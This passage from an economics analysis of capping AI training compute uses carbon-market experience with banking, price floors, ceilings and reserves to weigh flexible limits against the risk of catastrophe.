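If the danger from training compute comes from the gradual spread of capable models, it accumulates, and shifting some compute by a year may not matter much. If it comes from the pace of progress or from a single huge run, a burst of training in one year is worse than the same amount spread over several.

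Idle chip time can't be saved for later, but unused compute allowances can be if the rule permits it. Suppose an aggregate cap permits 10^27 operations a year and five developers each receive a fifth of it. One of them trains nothing for four years, then uses five years of allowances on a single run of 10^27 operations. The run would need only about 32,000 H100s working at full speed for a year. If the others used their normal shares, total compute that year would be 1.8 × 10^27 operations, nearly double the annual cap. With unlimited borrowing, the developer could do the same run in the first year, and if it went catastrophically wrong, nobody would be left to enforce repayment of the borrowed allowances.

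Saving also undermines a cap that tightens. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a regulator that wants to hold capability steady has to cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year. The developer's share falls from 2 × 10^26 operations in the first year to about 2.5 × 10^24 in the fifth. But saved allowances still permit the original number of operations, and by the fifth year each operation does 81 times as much as in the first. A developer that saved all its allowances could then do a run of about 3 × 10^26 operations, 121 times the size the regulator intended.

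The regulator could make saved allowances lose value over time. Pizer and Prest credit Yates and Cronshaw with the idea of a trading ratio, which makes an allowance saved today worth more or less than one allowance later. If a saved allowance lost two-thirds of its value each year, to match efficiency gains, the same developer's fifth-year run would be five times the intended size instead of 121 times. A per-run limit, tightened at the same pace, would prevent the remaining fivefold excess. Developers could then save allowances for a year in which they wanted to do more runs, though a regulator worried about the speed of the whole field would still want to limit how many they could use at once.

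## What price floors and ceilings have done in carbon markets

No government has run a market in training compute, so the best evidence on price floors and ceilings comes from pollution markets. Prices in several of these markets have reached the ceiling, and governments then had to decide whether to keep the price ceiling or the cap on pollution.

### A reserve that keeps selling out

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States. Virginia rejoined its ten member states in July 2026. Each allowance permits one short ton of carbon dioxide, and the states hold four auctions a year. Since 2014 they have kept a "cost containment reserve", a reserve-backed ceiling. If bids push the price above a trigger, the states sell reserve allowances until the price falls back to the trigger or the reserve is empty. They refill the reserve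 every January.

The reserve worked well at first. Breaking Energy's *RGGI releases results of first carbon auction under new cap* (2014) reports that the states sold all 5 million reserve allowances in March 2014, which was just enough to keep the price at the $4 trigger. The US Energy Information Administration reports that in December 2021 the states held the price at $13 by selling 3.9 million allowances, about a third of that year's reserve.

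RGGI's reserve has not kept the allowance price at or below the trigger price in the past two years. In March 2025, the whole reserve sold and the price still ended above the trigger (RGGI, 2025). RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026) describes the same outcome a year later. Both times the reserve ran out in the first auction of the year, leaving nothing to stop the price from rising.

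| Auction | Trigger price | Reserve allowances sold | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $4.00 | 5.0 million (all) | $4.00 |
| December 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 million | $13.00 |
| March 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 million (all) | $19.76 |
| September 2025 | $17.03 | none left | $22.25 |
| March 2026 | $18.22 | 7.8 million (all) | $24.99 |
| June 2026 | $18.22 | none left | $35.00 |

By September 2026 the price had reached $37.65, more than twice the trigger (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*). Virginia had added about 1.1 million new reserve allowances to that auction, too few to make much difference.

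RGGI's *Market Activity Statement* (2026) estimated in May that about 60 million more allowances were in circulation than companies needed to cover their current obligations, more than seven times the year's reserve. The owners were presumably saving these extra allowances for later years, when the cap will be much lower. A small reserve can't hold down a price driven by expected scarcity, because buyers can buy the whole reserve and save it too.

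Reserve allowances come on top of the cap, as RGGI explains, so the 2026 sale raised the year's supply in the ten states from about 78.5 million tons to 86.4 million. The states have made up for such sales only indirectly, by cutting their caps because companies had saved so many unused allowances. They cut 139.5 million allowances between 2014 and 2020, and 86.8 million between 2021 and 2025. In 2014 this lowered the cap from 91 million to 82.8 million, so supply stayed below the original cap even with the 5 million extra allowances. These cuts ended in 2025, and the rules for 2027 onwards don't include any more.

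Those rules, which the states agreed in July 2025, loosen the ceiling. They provide for two reserves of about 11.75 million allowances each, according to RGGI, with trigger prices of $19.50 and $29.25 that rise by 7% a year. September's price was above both. If it stays there, companies will buy all 23.5 million, and supply in the ten states will be about a third above the 2027 cap of 69.8 million. Supply will also be higher than in 2026, although the cap is lower.

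The reserves will stay the same size while the cap shrinks. By 2037 the cap will be about 9 million, less than half the size of the reserves. If companies buy everything in the reserves each year, the reduction from the 2025 cap will be 60% instead of 89%.

A compute cap could run into this problem much sooner. Suppose a regulator cuts its cap by two-thirds every year to keep up with better algorithms, but leaves the reserve at a tenth of the original cap. By the fourth year, the reserve would be nearly three times the cap. To avoid this, the regulator would have to shrink the reserve at the same rate as the cap.

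### Reserves taken from inside the cap

California, which shares a market with Québec, has a price floor, a reserve sold at two fixed prices and a price ceiling above both. According to *Cost Containment Information*, from the state's air regulator, CARB, a 2017 law required the ceiling and the two-price reserve. The regulator filled the reserve with allowances held back from the caps, so selling them doesn't raise the long-run total.

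If the reserve ran out, the state would sell companies as many extra tons as they needed to comply, at the ceiling price. The 2017 law requires the state to spend that money on cutting emissions by at least as many tons elsewhere.

California has not had to keep that promise in 2026, because its price has been near the floor. In February, companies paid only the minimum price and left some allowances unsold, according to *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction* (von Kaenel and Mulkern, 2026). The price was $28.81 in May and $32.48 in August (Jones, 2026, *California's latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage*). Even the August price was less than $5 above $27.94, the lowest bid listed in CARB's *CA-QC Joint Auction Summary Results Report* (2026). The state has kept the whole arrangement, and in September 2025 it extended the market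 to 2045 and told the regulator to maintain "robust price-containment mechanisms", according to ICAP, an international association of governments that run carbon markets.

Washington State copied much of California's design and ran into the opposite problem within months. Its market opened in 2023. That August, the quarterly auction settled at $63.03, against a floor of $22.20, according to the Environmental Defense Fund. The state held its first reserve auction the same month. The Washington Department of Ecology's *APCR Auction #1 August 2023 Public Proceeds Report* (2023) lists 527,000 allowances at each of two prices, $51.90 and $66.68.

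The state offered far more allowances in November. It sold 5 million, all at $51.90, about $11 below August's market price, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Public Proceeds Report*. Together, the two reserve auctions offered about a fifth as many allowances for immediate use as the year's four ordinary auctions combined.

These allowances also came from inside the cap, so selling them brought supply forward but left Washington no long-run excess to offset. In *Changes to APCR Allowance Schedule* (2023), the Washington Department of Ecology told companies that most of the reserve would go on sale in 2023 and 2024 if prices stayed high, with a small part held until 2026. All of it would sell at the lower price unless Washington joined the California market. The state has since kept its ceiling and reserve, and publishes new prices for them each year.

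If a compute regulator brought allowances forward in the same way, developers could do several years' worth of extra training when demand was highest.

### Triggers that moved

New Zealand's government repeatedly changed its ceiling price, the trigger for selling extra units from a reserve. The reserve held 7 million units, each covering one tonne of emissions, on top of the ordinary auction volume. The auction price first exceeded the trigger in September 2021, when units sold for NZ$53.85 (Carbon News, *NZU price crashes through CCR*, 2021). Before that auction, the climate minister had asked whether the trigger could be changed mid-year, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *NZ ETS auctions notes on the Cost Containment Reserve* (2021).

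New Zealand's government had planned a trigger price of NZ$51 for 2022, but raised it to NZ$70 and left the reserve at 7 million units (New Zealand Ministry for the Environment, *Release of updates to NZ ETS regulations and SGG levy*). The first auction of 2022 cleared at exactly NZ$70. *Goldilocks carbon auction* (Llewellyn, 2022) reports that buyers took 10.5 million of the 11.8 million units available. Only 4.8 million of those were ordinary units, so about 5.7 million came from the reserve, which more than doubled the auction's supply and used four-fifths of the year's reserve.

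Officials began to worry that the trigger was influencing the price it was meant to limit. In a 2022 Cabinet paper, the New Zealand Ministry for the Environment warned that traders might read the price settings as a sign of where the government expected the price to go. If traders expect the price to reach the ceiling, they will pay almost that much today, which helps trigger the sale.

After a successful legal challenge, the government reset the rules for 2024 to 2028. ICAP reports that the 2024 trigger price rose to at least NZ$184 and the price floor doubled to NZ$64. Three years earlier, the government had planned a 2024 trigger price of about NZ$53. The reset also tightened the supply of units to match the country's climate targets, not to make up for the reserve sales.

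New Zealand's government raised its price ceiling instead of loosening the cap, because a law set climate targets and people could sue over them. If a compute law stated a safety goal as well as a limit on the number of operations, courts might have similar grounds to stop a regulator from loosening the limit.

The oldest case is RECLAIM, a market in the Los Angeles area that let factories and power plants trade credits to emit nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. It had a price trigger but no extra credits to release when prices reached it. In 2000, during California's electricity crisis, old power plants ran much more than usual and needed far more credits. They could not install pollution controls in time, and the rules had not let anyone save credits from earlier years.

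The average price of a RECLAIM credit passed $15,000 a ton, the level the rules called a "backstop". But South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) explains that passing this level only obliged the regulator's chief officer to propose amendments. Nobody could buy a credit from the regulator at $15,000, so the backstop did not cap the price. Estimates at the time were that high credit prices added between $500 million and $2 billion to electricity costs in the summer of 2000. In 2001 the regulator took the large power plants out of the trading market and made them install controls. It later decided to phase out RECLAIM.

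Economists also found signs that some power plant owners used the credit market to their advantage. Owners with plants in the area paid significantly more for credits than other buyers did, possibly because expensive credits helped them justify higher electricity prices.

| | Was the ceiling reached? | Source of extra allowances | Was the excess made good? | What the regulator did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
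| RGGI | Yes, most recently in 2026 | Added to the cap | Only indirectly, through cuts that ended in 2025 | Enlarged the reserve from 2027 |
| California | Not in 2026; the price hit the floor | Reserve from inside the cap; ceiling sales would be extra | The law requires equal cuts elsewhere | Kept the rule |
| Washington | Yes, in 2023 | Inside the cap | No long-run excess | Sold more at the lower price, then kept the rule |
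| New Zealand | Yes, in 2021 and 2022 | Added to ordinary auctions | Supply tightened in 2023 for other reasons | Raised the trigger |
| RECLAIM | Yes, in 2000 | None | No extra credits to repay | Took power plants out of the market |

### Why prices end up at the floor or the ceiling

A price collar is likely to bind in ordinary years, not just unusual ones. *Expecting the Unexpected*, by Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, explains why, using only what people knew before California's carbon market opened. Nobody could say how much the state would emit without a carbon price, because that depended on economic growth and other climate policies. This uncertainty was much larger than the emissions cut that any politically acceptable carbon price could achieve, so the paper concludes that the price would very probably end at the floor or the ceiling.

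The earlier collar, with a floor of $90 million a unit, a ceiling of $110 million and a cap of 60 units, shows how this happens. Raising the price from the floor to the ceiling cuts developers' use by only 20 units. If their use without a rule is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 140 units, the price is between the floor and the ceiling only a quarter of the time.

In the same year, the carbon price in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative rose above its ceiling and California's fell to its floor. Demand for training compute is probably harder to forecast than a state's emissions, so a compute price would be even more likely to end up at its floor or ceiling. A regulator should therefore choose a floor and a ceiling that it could accept as ordinary taxes for years at a time.

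Laboratory markets make it easier to compare kinds of ceiling, because the experimenter can repeat the same shock under different rules. In one experiment with tradable permits, an unlimited ceiling kept high prices down, but auctions from a limited reserve were less effective. *Price and Quantity "Collars" for Stabilizing Emissions Allowance Prices* (Holt and Shobe, 2015) tested a collar that combined a minimum auction price with a soft ceiling. The experiment paid participants according to their results and subjected the market to random shocks. The collar increased the total gains from trading, but a rule that adjusted the quantity of allowances, modelled on the EU's, did not improve them comparably.

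A regulator can learn from these experiments how traders respond to a rule, but not whether holding the price down is worth the harm from extra allowances, which is the harder question for compute.

In a simulation of Europe's carbon market, price limits reduced expected excess abatement costs by up to 89%. Excess costs are those above the minimum needed to meet the same target. If the minimum were €100 billion and the existing rules cost €110 billion, the excess would be €10 billion, and an 89% reduction would save €8.9 billion.

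The saving arises because the European market covers only some sectors, such as power and heavy industry, while separate national rules cover others, such as cars and buildings. When cutting emissions costs more in one group than in the other, price limits help shift the cuts to the cheaper group. Price limits did better than quantity limits because they also make use of what firms know about their own technology.

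Compute has no obvious counterpart to the second group. If a regulator lets a developer use extra compute for a frontier run, it can't offset the danger by having a company outside frontier AI, such as a carmaker, train a smaller model. The 89% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a compute collar would save.

### Buyers, voters and revision times

RGGI's market is competitive because many companies take part. RGGI (2026) counted 55 bidders in the June auction, and the largest company accounted for 17% of expected demand. The market's independent monitor found no material evidence of collusion. A standard index of concentration, which would be 10,000 with a single bidder, was 523, about the same as for 19 equal bidders. Five equal AI developers would give an index of 2,000.

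RGGI also limits how much each bidder can buy. In the examples in RGGI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a bidder and its associated companies may together bid for at most 25% of the allowances on offer. That limit would do little in a market with four developers, since each could buy a quarter of the allowances without competing.

A compute cap would also face different political pressures. RGGI's states defend their larger reserves as a way to keep electricity affordable, and voters notice their electricity bills. A high price for compute allowances would fall first on a few rich companies and their investors, so fewer voters would demand relief. But the companies would have more at stake and could lobby harder.

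Slow revision would also be a problem for compute, where conditions change faster. RGGI began its latest review in autumn 2021, finished it in July 2025 and will apply the new rules from January 2027. The rules will already be out of date by then unless the price falls back below $29.25. In June 2026 the states were already planning to consider further measures.

### Repaying an overshoot

A government can undo most of the damage from extra carbon dioxide by lowering a later cap by the same amount, but it has to write that duty into the law at the start. RGGI's states had no such rule and are now adding larger reserves. California's law requires the state to spend the money from allowances sold at the price ceiling on equal cuts in emissions.

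For compute, the exchange rate between one year's units and the next's would change every year. If training becomes three times as efficient annually, one operation next year achieves as much as three today. A regulator that sold ten extra units this year could keep total effective compute over the two years unchanged by cutting next year's cap by three and a third units. Developers would still resist the cut, because each unit would be worth more to them by then.

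Offsetting the extra units later makes sense if the danger comes from how much capability the whole field accumulates and a year's delay does little harm. It fails if those units went into one training run that produced a dangerous model.

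## Whether catastrophic damage rules out a ceiling that can breach the cap

A compute cap should not have a price ceiling if a known danger lies just above the cap, because nobody can repay a catastrophe. If danger rises smoothly with compute, even steeply, a high enough ceiling still does more good than harm. The hardest case is when nobody knows how much compute would trigger the danger.

### When harm rises steeply but smoothly

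In the steep version of the earlier example (b = 4), the cap is 60 units. The 60th unit adds $100 million of expected harm, and each further unit adds $4 million more than the one before. When compute is worth $20 million a unit more than expected, allowances under the fixed cap trade at $120 million. The table shows what happens if the regulator sells unlimited extra allowances for less than that. Its last three columns are in millions of dollars.

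| Price ceiling | Extra units sold | Value to developers | Harm added | Net effect against the fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $104 million | 16 | 1,792 | 2,112 | −320 |
| $110 million | 10 | 1,150 | 1,200 | −50 |
| $112 million | 8 | 928 | 928 | 0 |
| $116 million | 4 | 472 | 432 | +40 |

The best ceiling when damage was flat was $104 million, which gained $160 million in a year like this. With steep damage, the same ceiling loses twice that amount. The best ceiling for steep damage is $116 million, and it gains only $40 million.

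In general, if compute is worth θ more than expected, the regulator should sell θ/(b + c) extra units, for a gain of θ²/[2(b + c)]. A steeper damage curve (a higher b) shrinks the gain but never eliminates it. If b were 40, the regulator should sell about half a unit at a ceiling of $119.5 million, for a gain of about $5 million. A government might reasonably decide that so small a gain doesn't justify having a ceiling.

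Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, works out the best combination of a cap and an unlimited ceiling when there is no price floor. The cap should be tighter than it would be without a ceiling, and the ceiling should be higher than the best tax if marginal damage is rising. As marginal damage gets steeper, both the cap and the ceiling should rise, and firms should reach the ceiling less often. In the compute example, the best cap without a floor is 44 units with a $104 million ceiling when marginal damage is flat, and 56 units with a $116 million ceiling when it is steep.

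These ceilings suit a regulator that knows how large the surprises will be. Suppose compute turns out to be worth $40 million a unit more than expected, rather than $20 million more. At a ceiling of $116 million, developers buy 24 extra allowances, for a net loss of $480 million. If the regulator had only four extra allowances to sell, the same surprise would produce a net gain of $120 million. Steep damage is therefore a much stronger argument against unlimited sales than against a small reserve.

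### When the regulator knows the threshold

Suppose that expected harm jumps at 66 units, six above the cap. In a year when compute is worth $20 million more than expected, developers facing an unlimited ceiling of $110 million use 70 units and cross the threshold. A ceiling of $116 million would stop them at 64, but they would cross the threshold even then if compute were worth just over $22 million more than expected.

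The regulator can make a price ceiling with unlimited allowances safe only if it knows the most that compute could ever be worth. If the ceiling has a reserve of four allowances instead, developers can't use more than 64 units, however much they would pay, as long as the government enforces the limit.

The regulator could instead charge more for each extra allowance, so that the price followed marginal damage. Weisbach (2009) argues in *Instrument Choice Is Instrument Design* that taxes and permits are nearly equivalent once a government can adjust them in this way. But at a known threshold the price would have to rise so sharply that nobody would pay it, and the schedule would then work as a cap.

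A reserve also needs a margin for error. If auditors undercount compute by 5%, a recorded total of 64 units means a true total of about 67, which is past the threshold. The regulator should first set the maximum, allowing for unreported compute and measurement error, and then decide how much of it to hold in reserve.

The claim that damage jumps at a known number of operations is hard to defend on the technical evidence, but a treaty could create such a jump. If China would treat any American training above an agreed total as a violation and abandon its own limits, damage would jump at that total regardless of what the models can do. Selling unlimited permits at the ceiling price would then be a serious mistake unless both countries had agreed to it.

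### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Expected marginal damage can be flat when the threshold is unknown. In the earlier example, a $10 billion disaster was equally likely to begin anywhere between zero and 100 units, so each unit adds $100 million of expected damage. A tax of $100 million a unit is then exactly right, and a fixed cap does worse.

That result no longer holds if the disaster is much larger. If it would cost more than $18 billion, each unit adds over $180 million of expected harm, which is more than any unit is worth to developers. The regulator should then stop all frontier training, and whether it uses a tax or a cap hardly matters.

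A regulator may also doubt that any threshold exists. Suppose it sees a one-in-10,000 chance that a threshold for a $100 trillion disaster lies somewhere between zero and 100 units. Each unit then again adds $100 million of expected harm, so a tax is ideal. If the chance is above about one in 5,600, the regulator should ban all training. If it is below one in 25,000, every unit is worth its risk and no limit is needed. The choice between a tax and a cap matters only between these two probabilities. Real training runs probably vary more in value than these units do, which would widen the range, but people's estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of five.

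Rampa and D'Amato (2015), in *Living on the Edge of the Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for pollution. In their model, each unit of emissions brings one unit of benefit, and a disaster wipes out that benefit and causes a further loss X. If the emissions level that triggers the disaster is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 100, a planner who considers only the current period should emit (100 − X)/2 units. This is 40 units when X is 20, 20 units when X is 60, and none once X reaches 100.

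The model also includes "dangerous learning". A planner who pollutes more without causing a disaster learns that the threshold is higher than the level reached, and so has a reason to move closer to it. A compute regulator could likewise treat each harmless use of the ceiling as permission for a larger breach of the cap. If a breach caused extinction, the regulator could not learn from the mistake.

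Marginal damage can rise sharply at the cap even when the threshold's location is unknown. Suppose everyone agrees that 60 units are safe, and that a threshold, if there is one, is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100. Even if the chance that it exists is only one in 10,000, and crossing it would cause a $100 trillion loss, each unit above 60 adds $250 million of expected harm, more than any unit is worth. Expected marginal damage therefore jumps from zero to $250 million at 60 units, and the regulator should hold the total there.

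A flat tax would do this badly, because it would have to be $120 million per unit to keep developers to 60 units when compute is valuable. When compute is worth $20 million per unit less than expected, developers would use only 20 units, giving up training worth $4 billion for no gain in safety. Uncertainty about the threshold favours a tax only if the threshold could lie well below the cap as well as above it.

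### Pizer's simulations of a climate catastrophe

In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) tested whether the threat of catastrophe reverses the usual case for taxing carbon. He modified DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy, in which emissions build up, warm the planet and reduce output. His version had 13 uncertain parameters, with more than a thousand possible combinations.

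In the model, the share of output lost at T degrees of warming is

loss = D(T/3)^d / (1 + D(T/3)^d)

D is 1.3%, so three degrees of warming reduces output by about 1.3% whatever the value of the exponent d. The exponent determines how sharply damage rises beyond three degrees.

| Exponent d | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 6°C | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% | 4.9% | Price |
| 6 | 1.3% | 45% | About equal |
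| 12 | 1.3% | 98% | Quantity |

For each exponent, Pizer searched for the best carbon tax and the best set of tradable permits from 2010 to 2060, with no revisions during that period. He assumed that emissions would fall cheaply to a low level in 2060 so that the distant future would not dominate the results.

With d = 2, the best tax brought an expected gain of $138 billion and the best permit policy only $20 billion. With d = 12, both brought more than $34 trillion, and permits were better by over $600 billion, less than 2% of the total gain. The two policies did equally well at about d = 6, where six degrees of warming would destroy nearly half of world output. Even for the most sudden catastrophes Pizer tried, the best permit policy was at most 10% better than the best tax.

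The danger of catastrophe made the best policies much stricter but had much less effect on the ranking of the two instruments. With d = 12, the best tax started at $35 per ton of carbon and passed $500 by 2060, compared with a rise from $8 to $30 with d = 2. The best limit on emissions fell from 10 billion tons of carbon a year to less than 8 billion, instead of rising from 13 billion to nearly 34 billion.

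One of the two reasons Pizer gives for the small gap is that both policies prevent the catastrophe, and preventing it is worth far more than the extra cost of using a tax. A tax costs more because it has to be high enough for the years when emissions are hardest to cut, so it cuts them more than necessary in other years.

The second reason is that permits don't directly limit temperature, which causes the damage, but only emissions. In the model, a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the planet by about 1.5 to 4.4 degrees. A permit limit has to be strict enough for the worst case, so it too is stricter than necessary most of the time.

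These simulations assumed the threshold was known to be three degrees, which favours permits. Pizer also considered a threshold that could lie anywhere from three degrees below the pre-industrial temperature to nine degrees above it. Averaged over that range, a damage curve with d = 6 looks much like one with d = 2, for which a tax is clearly better.

The point about temperature applies even more strongly to compute, because a cap on operations doesn't directly limit capability or harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats training compute as a less direct proxy for risk than a model's capabilities. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at 66 of today's units of compute, but a new method might let each unit do the work of 1.5. To be safe, the regulator has to set the cap at 44 units. If the new method never arrives, the cap is 22 units too strict.

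This weakness doesn't justify abandoning limits altogether. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI risks well. But the weakness means that a fixed cap gives less protection than its exact number suggests, so allowing a small breach gives up less certainty than it seems to.

### Whether the result holds for extinction

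Pizer measured the gap between the instruments as a share of what either one achieves. When the loss is extinction, even a small share can mean millions of deaths. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% with no policy, 1% under the best cap and 1.5% under the best tax. The cap reduces the risk by 9 percentage points and the tax by 8.5, so the cap is about 6% better. But the half-point difference amounts to 40 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

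The comparison still matters for deciding which policy to propose. If a government were 60% likely to adopt the tax and 50% likely to adopt the cap, proposing the tax would reduce expected risk by 5.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the cap. Pizer's advice to care more about getting a strict policy than about its form still holds here, as long as the policy that is easier to get adopted is almost as safe.

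That condition is doubtful for two reasons. In Pizer's simulations, a high enough tax could rule out catastrophe because they included only a limited number of possible futures, and he warns that this might not be possible in reality. A compute regulator can't list every price that a developer or a government might be willing to pay. The harm in his model builds up over decades, whereas a single training run might cause an AI catastrophe. The 10% figure is therefore a poor guide if the danger comes from one very large run, though it is more useful if the danger builds up across the whole field.

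A regulator can test a proposed breach by comparing its savings with the risk it adds. If selling extra allowances saves $10 billion and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output, the breach is worthwhile only if it adds less than one in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe. The table gives the largest acceptable increase in risk for other savings. In the last column, the loss is 8 billion lives at $10 million each, as before.

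| Saving from the breach | Loss of $100 trillion | Loss of $80 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 800 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 80,000 |

Nobody can measure changes in AI risk this small, so the test will rarely settle an argument, but it does show how large a saving must be to outweigh even a slight risk.

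Whether a small increase in risk is acceptable depends on the size of the loss. Weisbach reports that in a climate simulation by the International Energy Agency (IEA), a rigid cap gave a 98.5% chance of avoiding five degrees of warming, while a cap with a price floor and ceiling gave a 98.3% chance at less than a third of the cost. The IEA's *Assessing the Value of Price Caps and Floors* concludes that rigid targets carry more economic risk with little or no advantage for the climate. That seems reasonable for climate policy, but if the outcome to avoid were extinction, the difference of 0.2 percentage points would be worth $160 trillion at the same value per life.

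The test applies to compute below the cap too. If the 61st unit adds too much risk to be worth $120 million, and danger rises smoothly, then the 60th unit adds almost as much risk and was probably not worth allowing at $100 million. Someone who accepts the cap but rejects every possible ceiling is therefore arguing for a tighter cap, unless they believe that danger jumps just above the cap or that breaching it does some other harm, such as causing a treaty to collapse.

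### Planning for the worst case

The break-even test requires probabilities, and some economists think that a regulator without reliable ones should plan for the worst case. *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) applies this idea to carbon. In the paper, the regulator considers every probability distribution that fits the evidence and judges each policy by its highest expected total of costs and damage under any of them.

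If the evidence gives only upper and lower limits on costs and on how steeply they rise, Hill proves that the best quantity is at least as good as the best tax. If the regulator knows nothing about the slope of marginal cost except that it is positive, the quantity is strictly better, as long as the tax could lead to more than one level of restraint. This holds whatever the regulator believes about damage.

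In Hill's proof, the tax loses because it can cause too much restraint, not because it can allow too much pollution. Suppose a regulator taxes compute at $100 million a unit, expecting developers to forgo 40 units. The cost of forgoing each additional unit rises as expected to $99 million at the 39th, but then hardly rises, reaching $100 million only at the 79th. Developers therefore forgo 79 units instead of 40. Even if marginal damage is nearly flat (b = 0.25), the extra restraint costs about $3.9 billion and avoids only about $3.7 billion of harm.

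Hill's result is therefore not evidence that a price ceiling would allow a catastrophe. Under a cap with a ceiling and no floor, developers never hold back more than the cap requires, so this mistake can't happen. It could happen with a price floor if the regulator withheld allowances without limit. But Hill's reasoning doesn't support a ceiling either. A regulator that plans for the worst case has already accounted for the highest possible costs in its cap, and adding a ceiling can't improve the worst outcome.

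Hill's assumptions about what a regulator knows fit compute quite well. He contacted 14 lead authors from the relevant chapter of the latest UN climate report, and several of the five who replied said the report's data couldn't support strong conclusions about the cost curve. Nobody has even comparable data for compute. But Hill's conclusion depends on assuming a strong dislike of uncertainty. When he relaxes that assumption enough, neither instrument is consistently better. He also shows that Weitzman's comparison of slopes becomes more relevant again as the evidence about costs improves.

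CORE Econ's *Prudential policies to address fundamental uncertainty about environmental tipping points*, a section of an economics textbook, makes a simpler case for caution. It compares a policymaker to someone looking for the best view on a windy hill after dark, near a cliff they can't see. A sensible person stays well back from the edge, even if the best view is closer to it. The textbook considers legal limits on emissions cautious in this sense because they guarantee safety, which it says a tax doesn't.

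A cap on training compute guarantees safety only if it is below the level at which catastrophic damage begins, and nobody knows where that level is. The distance between the two still matters for designing a price ceiling, because letting developers exceed the cap slightly is tolerable only if the cap is well below the dangerous level.

### Designs that limit the breach

Several designs keep some of a price ceiling's flexibility without allowing unlimited compute. The table compares four of them with a fixed cap of 60 units when damage is steep. The third column assumes that compute is equally likely to be worth $20 million a unit more or less than expected.

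| Rule added to the cap | Most compute developers can use | Average yearly gain over the fixed cap | Effect if compute is worth $40 million more than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of $84 million, no ceiling | 60 units | $20 million | None |
| Unlimited ceiling of $116 million | 100 units | $20 million | Loss of $480 million |
| Four-unit reserve at $116 million | 64 units | $20 million | Gain of $120 million |
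| Floor of $84 million and four-unit reserve at $116 million | 64 units | $40 million | Gain of $120 million |

Murray, Newell and Pizer proposed such a reserve for carbon in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (2008), as a compromise between people who want to limit costs and people who want to limit emissions. If the maximum were 64 units of compute, the regulator would issue 60 allowances and hold four in reserve.

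The reserve is better than setting the cap at 64 because developers get the extra four units only when they are valuable enough to justify the harm. With a cap of 64, developers would use those units even in an ordinary year, when their harm would exceed their value by $40 million. In a year when compute is worth $20 million less per unit than expected, the net loss would be $120 million.

The regulator should plan as if developers will use the whole reserve every year, since power companies in the north-eastern United States have twice bought a full year's reserve of emissions allowances at the year's first auction. It could also refuse to sell from the reserve until it has tested the newest models.

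A price floor without a ceiling is the safest way to add flexibility. When compute is worth $20 million less than expected, the regulator withholds four allowances, and developers stop at 56 units. This achieves half the benefit of the floor and reserve together. Developers can't exceed the cap as long as the regulator cancels the withheld allowances. However, a floor doesn't help developers facing very high prices, so it won't satisfy people whose main worry is cost.

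Another design keeps a fixed limit on each run but lets total compute vary. If no run may exceed five units, selling ten extra allowances permits two more runs of that size but none larger. This design doesn't help much if the danger comes from how fast the field advances, because extra runs speed that up too.

Developers might still disguise their largest runs. Faivre and Cen expect companies to restructure to avoid any rule that holds them liable above a training-compute threshold, so the regulator would have to count linked runs together. If it did, the limit would prevent the most frightening use of extra allowances better than a high price would.

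### Lobbying for a looser ceiling

Opponents of any ceiling can object that it lets developers lobby to weaken the cap without attacking it openly. They can ask for a slightly lower ceiling price or a slightly larger reserve, and each request will sound technical. The north-eastern states are about to enlarge their reserve after this kind of pressure over costs.

In the steep example, a four-unit reserve priced at $116 million gains $40 million in a valuable year. If developers persuaded the regulator to expand it to ten units and lower the price to $110 million, it would lose $50 million. On those figures alone, the reserve is worth having if the developers' chance of success is below 44%.

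But a government may not keep a cap without a price ceiling through a year of very high prices. Weisbach argues that governments will loosen a strict cap if it proves very costly, so such a cap provides less certainty than its supporters claim. The Los Angeles regulator made large power plants install pollution controls when it took them out of its smog market, but a government under pressure from AI companies might repeal its cap without replacing it.

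Repeal would be far worse than a small breach. Without a cap, developers would use all 100 units in a year when compute is valuable and damage is steep. The extra 40 would be worth $4 billion to them but would add $7.2 billion of expected harm, a net loss of $3.2 billion. If a reserve reduced the chance of repeal by one percentage point, that reduction would be worth $32 million, nearly as much as the reserve's direct benefit.

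If the threshold is 66 units, a reserve of four is safe because it keeps the maximum at 64, but expanding the reserve to ten would take developers past the threshold, as would repealing the cap. The regulator would have to judge whether expansion or repeal was more likely. Writing the 64-unit maximum into the law would make expansion less likely, because officials could adjust the price of reserve allowances but only the legislature could increase their number.
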